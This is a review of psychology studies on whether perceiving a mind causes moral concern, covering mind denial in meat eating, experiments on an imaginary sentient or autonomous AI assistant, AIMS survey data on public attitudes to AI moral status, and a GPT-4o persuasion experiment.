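People can also decide how to treat something first and then adjust their view of its mind to fit. Eating meat is the best-studied example. Most people dislike hurting animals, yet most eat them, and they can reduce the conflict by thinking that the animals they eat don't feel or understand much.

In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues first asked Australian students about 32 animals. The more mind an animal seemed to have, the less willing students were to eat it (a correlation of −.42) and the more wrong they thought eating it would be (.80). These correlations are across animals, and they don't show whether people avoid eating animals that seem to have more of a mind or see less mind in animals they like to eat.

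In Study 2, the team changed what people knew about an animal's fate. Sixty-six meat eaters saw a picture of a cow or a sheep and read that it would move to another paddock and eat grass. After an unrelated task, they saw the other animal and read that it would be killed, butchered and sold in supermarkets. They rated each animal on 15 mental capacities, from 1 to 7. The grazing animal averaged 4.30 and the one bound for slaughter 4.08, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*).

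In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with a much larger sample of 959 American meat eaters and found a slightly smaller difference (*d* = 0.30). As in the original study, participants always rated the grazing animal first, so the animal bound for slaughter could have scored lower simply because people give lower ratings the second time, perhaps out of boredom. Study 3 of the original paper offers some reassurance. People who expected to eat meat shortly afterwards denied more mind to food animals, and those who denied more felt less bad about eating meat.

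The effect is also small in everyday terms. Meat eaters lowered their rating of the animal's mind by about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, and a cow with a score of 4.08 still has a mind by most people's standards. The effect might grow over a lifetime of eating meat, but nobody has measured that. The studies do show that we can't tell from a correlation between perceived mind and concern how much of the concern comes from the perception.

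### Giving a machine feelings

To test whether perceiving a mind in something causes people to care about it, researchers have to change only that perception. This is hard to do with cows, because people already have views about them, but easier with an invented machine.

In the 2025 ratings by Ladak and colleagues, people rated every AI system above a rock and below an ant as a moral patient. On a scale from 0 to 100, the rock scored 12, the Roomba vacuum cleaner 18, and an adult human 95. The highest-scoring AI system was Jennie, a robotic puppy, at 36. People thought ChatGPT was about as capable of pleasure and pain as the rock.

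Machines rated higher on experience also tended to receive more moral concern. A rating 10 points higher on experience went with a rating about 4 points higher as a moral patient, compared with about 2 points for agency. But Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, was rated highest on agency and near the bottom as a moral patient. The four systems rated highest as moral patients all had physical bodies, and one of them was a Tesla. Some participants may have been thinking of what repairs would cost the owner, although the team's further analysis suggests that this was not the main reason for the high ratings.

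Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, varied the mental capacities an AI was described as having. In four preregistered experiments, 2,702 Americans read about Corion, an imaginary office assistant. When described as autonomous, Corion switched itself on when a breeze cooled the room, dropped its calculations and chose to read about wind. When described as sentient, it felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content for hours. Other participants read that Corion could do none of this. Everyone then learned that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

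Experiment 1 varied only autonomy and Experiment 2 only sentience. Experiments 3 and 4 combined the two, so that Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The table gives the effects on two questionnaires, one about the moral treatment of AIs in general, such as whether they deserve respect, and one about the harm that AIs may do to people. The values for Experiments 3 and 4 are approximate conversions to *d* from the published statistics.

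| Experiment | People | Moral treatment: autonomy | Moral treatment: sentience | Perceived harm: autonomy | Perceived harm: sentience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.44 | – | 0.28 | – |
| 2 | 256 | – | 0.24 (not significant) | – | 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.24 | No reliable effect |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.11 | No reliable effect |

Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience raised moral consideration more than autonomy did, while autonomy raised perceived threat more. Both results have a natural explanation. A machine that can feel can be hurt, which gives people a reason to consider its welfare. A machine that picks its own goals could pick ones that are bad for people, a risk that the ability to feel doesn't create by itself.

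Experiment 2 is an apparent exception, since describing Corion as sentient did make AI seem more harmful. Participants had been told nothing about Corion's autonomy, and this description also raised its perceived autonomy by 1.64 standard deviations. The later experiments separately told participants whether Corion could act on its own, and describing it as sentient no longer made AI seem more threatening. The researchers favor the explanation that assumed autonomy made AI seem more harmful in Experiment 2. Some exploratory analyses support this, but the researchers also note that ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime and may have changed what people feared.

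The evidence that sentience has a larger effect on moral consideration is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The advantage was clearest in Experiment 3, but even there the gap between 0.41 and 0.22 is not quite large enough to rule out chance. In Experiment 4, the largest, the two effects were nearly equal. The team's meta-analysis does find larger effects for sentience overall (0.90 versus 0.70), but those averages include ratings of Corion's mind, which changed far more than participants' moral views did. In Experiment 4, giving Corion either capacity raised moral consideration above the level for a machine with neither, but adding the other made no reliable difference.

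These experiments give the best evidence that perceiving a mind causes some moral concern, though the effect appears modest. In Experiment 2, describing Corion as sentient raised ratings of its mind by 2.14 standard deviations but raised moral consideration by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. The comparison is a little unfair, since people rated Corion's mind but answered the moral questions about AIs in general, and someone could care about Corion without extending that concern to other AIs.

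## Does a wide moral circle predict concern for AI?

People who already care about foreigners, chickens and apple trees seem more likely than most to care about AI. This would follow if moral concern spreads outwards, because people with wide moral circles would be closer to including machines. But AI may be a special case where people's feelings about technology matter more than the size of their moral circles.

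### Who cares about AI?

In *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, Pauketat and Anthis (2022) tested many possible predictors. They recruited 300 Americans through Prolific and analysed the answers of 283. Participants read that "robots/AI" covered robots, virtual copies of human brains and problem-solving computer programs, whether these exist now or may exist in the future.

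The predictors came in five groups:

- **Perspective:** how much people plan for the future, and whether they think in abstract or concrete terms.
- **Relational:** how much they favour social hierarchy, and how strongly they identify as science-fiction fans.
- **Expansive:** traits and beliefs that reach beyond the self, such as openness to experience, seeing oneself as a global citizen, and techno-animism, the belief that technology can have a spirit or a kind of life.
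- **Technological:** attitudes such as feeling threatened by AI, and substratism, which means giving AI less moral weight because it is made of non-biological material.
- **Affective:** the emotions people feel towards AI.

Pauketat and Anthis entered demographics into their regressions first and then added the groups in this order, because they theorised that attitudes to technology build on more general traits. The table gives standardised coefficients for three of the nine outcomes, each taken from the step at which the predictor was first entered. The figure for science-fiction fans is therefore adjusted for age and politics, but not for substratism or emotions.

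| Predictor | Seeing minds in future AIs | 12-entity MES | Excluding AIs from fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract thinking | −.01 | .19 | .00 |
| Science-fiction fan identity | .30 | .07 | −.36 |
| Global citizenship | .16* | .23 | −.16* |
| Openness to experience | .01 | −.05 | .04 |
| Techno-animism | .28 | .02 | −.38 |
| Substratism | −.30 | −.18* | .48 |
| Positive emotions towards AI | .19 | .08 | −.29 |

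*No longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

A negative number in the last column means more concern for AI. Science-fiction fans, techno-animists and people with warm feelings about AI were less likely to exclude it from considerations of fairness, but they didn't have reliably wider moral circles. People who think abstractly had wider circles but were no more concerned about AI. Global citizenship was the main exception, with some link to all three outcomes. Openness to experience predicted none of them, although the two questions used may be too few to measure it well.

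If concern for AI were just part of having a wide moral circle, the same traits should predict both. In Pauketat and Anthis's study, all the predictors together explained 70% of the variation in how much people excluded AI from considerations of fairness, but only 17% of the variation in scores on the Moral Expansiveness Scale (MES). The comparison is somewhat unfair, because they chose many of the predictors for their relevance to technology.

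Some of that 70% also reflects overlap between the measures. One substratism item reads "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans", and one item in the fairness measure reads "I believe that considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too". Agreeing with the first is close to disagreeing with the second. Likewise, the positive emotions include compassion for AI, which is hard to separate from moral concern for it.

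### Machines on the MES

Pauketat and Anthis treated the MES as one of their outcomes, not as a predictor of concern for AI. Their 12-entity version included both "robots" and "AI". Total scores correlated at .30 with support for policies protecting AI, .24 with willingness to campaign for AI rights, and .16 with seeing minds in future AIs. The correlation with seeing minds in current AIs was .08 and not significant.

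Even these modest correlations probably overstate how far concern for other entities predicts concern for AI, because the total score includes two ratings of machines. If the other ten ratings were uncorrelated with support for AI policies, while the two machine ratings together correlated with it at .5 and had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the total would still correlate with policy support. The standard deviation of the whole scale was 4.78, so that correlation would be .5 × 1.5 / 4.78 = .16, about half of the reported .30, even though concern for people or animals did not generalise to AI.

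The team also ran a factor analysis, which identifies questions whose answers rise and fall together. They found six factors and grouped them into three dimensions of moral consideration: mind perception, psychological expansion (how widely people draw their moral circles) and practical consideration (support for treating AI fairly and giving it rights, along with valuing the feelings of future AIs).

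Seven of the MES ratings formed a single factor: those of a neighbour, someone of a different religion, a charity worker, a refugee, a murderer, a chimpanzee and a chicken. The ratings of robots and AI barely belonged to it. Their loadings, which measure how closely a rating tracks a factor, were .13 and .16. They had loadings of .37 and .39 on the factor for AI rights, and similar ones on a small factor shared with apple trees. In this sample, concern for machines had more to do with a person's other views about AI than with their concern for refugees or chickens. The factors could still correlate, so the analysis doesn't rule out a weaker connection.

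### Animals, the environment and AI

*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) gives a more direct test, because it asks about AI, animals and the environment separately. The survey's first wave questioned 1,232 American adults in late 2021 and weighted their answers to match the census. People who gave more moral consideration to animals and to the environment also tended to give more to AI.

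This is the best evidence for the simple prediction, but the wording of the questions makes some correlation likely. Participants rated their agreement with nearly identical sentences about each kind of entity, such as "Animals deserve to be included in the moral circle" and "Sentient robots/AIs deserve to be included in the moral circle". Anyone who tends to agree with statements would score high on both.

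The team also cited as support its finding that being vegan predicted more moral consideration of AI. That result may depend on very few people. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis report in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (2026) that only 0.5% of the nationally representative sample in the 2024 wave was vegan. At that rate, the 2021 survey would have included about six vegans. In the earlier study by Pauketat and Anthis, people who restricted animal products in their diet were not reliably more likely than meat eaters to see minds in future AIs or to think that fairness applies to AI. They did donate more when given the option to donate a $2 bonus, but most of the donations went to animal and wildlife charities.

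Political differences provide another, more indirect test of whether concern generalises to AI. Liberals have somewhat wider moral circles than conservatives, but in the study by Law and colleagues, conservatives showed slightly more concern for AI. Dolan explains that this finding comes from the pooled Prolific samples, in which people rated targets such as supercomputers. The preregistered study also included a category of technological agents. When Law described the results to Dolan, he listed human outgroups, animals and future generations as the distant targets for which liberals show more concern, and did not mention technology.

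The difference may not be reliable. In Pauketat and Anthis's study of 283 people, conservatives were slightly more inclined than liberals to exclude AI from fairness (a coefficient of .17), though this fell just short of significance after correction. The effects in the two studies are small and in opposite directions.

Even a reliable political difference would not settle whether a wide moral circle predicts concern for AI, because ideology explains too little of the variation in moral circles to substitute for measuring them. Conservatives could care slightly more about AI on average even if, among both liberals and conservatives, the people with the widest circles cared about it most. The result does count against the idea that whatever makes liberals' circles wider also extends them to machines.

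### Is there a bias against silicon?

People may have a specific bias against AI that a wide moral circle does little to reduce. *Substratism* reports five preregistered studies, with 2,129 participants, that developed a questionnaire to measure such a bias. The first study cut a large pool of items to eight, which all measured a single attitude. The next two confirmed this in new samples and compared the scores with other beliefs and prejudices.

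Substratism correlated with some attitudes and habits involving AI, such as feeling threatened by it and how much people interacted with it, but had little or no correlation with other prejudices or their usual causes. Pauketat and Anthis had found a hint of this with an earlier six-item measure. It correlated at only .16 with a preference for social hierarchy, a preference that is moderately linked to speciesism, the corresponding bias against animals.

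If the same is true in general, a person could be free of racism and speciesism and still think that a machine doesn't matter morally. People who have one of these three biases don't necessarily seem to have the others, though many philosophers would see the biases as alike, since each gives less weight to a being because of the kind of thing it is.

The last two studies tested whether the scores predict people's choices. High scorers were more likely to put humans and animals ahead of AIs in moral dilemmas and when choosing which charities should receive donations. Low scorers were more likely to choose to learn about an AI rights charity and its petition. These choices are better evidence than more agreement ratings would be, though clicking to read about a charity takes much less commitment than supporting it.

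A person with a wide moral circle could still give AI a low priority. When a charity for AIs competes with one for animals, somebody who cares a great deal about animals has a reason to choose the animals, even if they have no objection to including AI too.

It is also unclear how much of this is bias. Someone may give a silicon being less weight just because it is silicon, which is like dismissing an animal's pain because it isn't human pain. Or they may do so because they think silicon cannot feel, a factual belief that may be right or wrong and that evidence could change. Both kinds of people would agree with a statement like "artificial beings always count for less than humans."

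### Current AI, sentient AI and rights

People's answers also depend on which AI they have in mind. Pauketat and Anthis asked whether the feelings of artificial beings are worth the same as human feelings, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (definitely). The average was 1.92 for AIs existing in 2021 and 3.15 for future ones. The two ratings correlated at .59, so many people who dismissed current AIs gave some weight to future ones.

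Support for AI rights was more closely related to views about future AIs than to views about current ones. Valuing the feelings of future AIs correlated at .72 with support for protective policies and .75 with willingness to campaign, compared with .55 and .52 for current AIs. People who favour AI rights may mostly be thinking about what AI could become. But few participants strongly favoured these rights, with average support for the policies at 2.50 on a five-point scale and average willingness to campaign at 2.67 out of 7.

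Most questions in the AIMS survey are about sentient AIs. In the 2021 survey, Pauketat and colleagues found that 75% of respondents agreed that such AIs deserve respect, and 48% agreed that they deserve to be included in the moral circle. Only about a quarter agreed that AI welfare is one of the most important social issues, and few were willing to join a demonstration against the mistreatment of sentient AIs. These percentages exclude people with no opinion, about one in six on questions like these.

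Someone can agree that a sentient AI deserves respect while believing that no such AI exists or ever will, so agreeing commits them to little. The quarter who called AI welfare a major issue had to make a judgment about the present world. Their answer is much less common, but it is a better sign of active concern.

In the newest wave, from late 2024, 17% of the 1,099 people in the nationally representative sample believed that sentient AIs already existed, 45% did not, and the rest were unsure. When asked whether sentient AI is possible, 35% said yes, 25% said no and 40% were unsure. Pauketat and colleagues report an average of 3.81 out of 7 on an index of support for sentient AIs, which covers legal rights, welfare standards and willingness to protest. That is just below the neutral point of 4, but "no opinion" also counts as a 4, so the average would look neutral even if many people had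 no view.

Support for a global ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. This support does not necessarily reflect moral concern for AIs, because a person might want a ban either to spare AIs from suffering or to protect humans from them. In 2021, an index of caution that included the question about a ban was unrelated to moral consideration of sentient AIs, which suggests that most supporters were not thinking mainly of the AIs' welfare.

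Opinion about AI was surprisingly stable when ChatGPT appeared. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) compared 93 measures from 2021 and spring 2023, and only nine had changed significantly. People saw more mind in current AIs and felt more threatened by them. Support for welfare standards and for treating sentient AIs with respect fell slightly, though not significantly. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that growing fear of AI could reduce concern for it. This is possible, but two surveys with no reliable fall in concern are weak evidence for it.

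The 2024 wave also casts doubt on some of the other studies. In addition to the main representative sample, the team surveyed 1,510 people through Prolific's own representative-sample option. The Prolific group had more experience with AI and was more liberal, but showed less moral concern for AI and saw less mind in it. Differences in demographics and experience explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern, so researchers can't easily correct for it by reweighting their data. Pauketat and Anthis recruited through Prolific, as did Law and colleagues for the samples in which conservatives gave AI more concern. Their results may understate how much the public cares about AI, and the links they found with other traits may not hold in the wider population.

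### Can a chatbot change people's minds?

An online experiment with 397 Americans from Prolific gives some idea of how firmly people hold these views. Participants read about digital humans, future computer simulations that would copy people's bodies and brains in exact detail. The description stated that these beings would have the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as biological humans. Participants then rated how bad it would be to harm a digital human, and how bad to harm a chimpanzee, from 0 (not at all bad) to 100 (as bad as harming a typical human).

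The averages were 44 for the digital human and 84 for the chimpanzee. Many participants evidently did not accept the description, since the average rating for capacity to suffer was only 54 for the digital human, against 87 for the chimpanzee. The experimenters conclude that people care less about digital humans mainly because they doubt that such beings could feel.

Their own figures suggest that doubt about digital suffering is only part of the explanation. Across the ratings, an extra 10 points of perceived capacity to suffer went with about 6.5 more points on how bad it would be to do harm. At that rate, the 34-point difference in perceived capacity to suffer between the chimpanzee and the digital human would account for about 22 of the 40 points between them on harm. The other 18 could reflect a bias against digital beings, but a single slider measures beliefs about suffering imprecisely,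 and a better measure might explain more of the gap.

Each participant then had a four-round conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. It argued to half of them that harming a digital human would be as bad as harming a biological one, and made the same case for chimpanzees to the other half. The average rating for harming a digital human rose from 44 to 57, an effect of 0.59 standard deviations. The rating for chimpanzees rose from 84 to 88, but it had less room to rise.

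A 12-point change after four exchanges is large for a moral attitude, and it suggests that many people had not thought much about digital humans before. But some participants may have changed their answers only to please the experimenters. At the end, they saw their original answers and could revise them if their views had changed, which made the study's purpose fairly obvious. They also gave their final ratings in the same session, straight after hearing one side of the argument. If the change disappeared within a few weeks, it would be weak evidence of how people will treat digital minds. A chatbot arguing the other side might also have changed their ratings just as much in the opposite direction.
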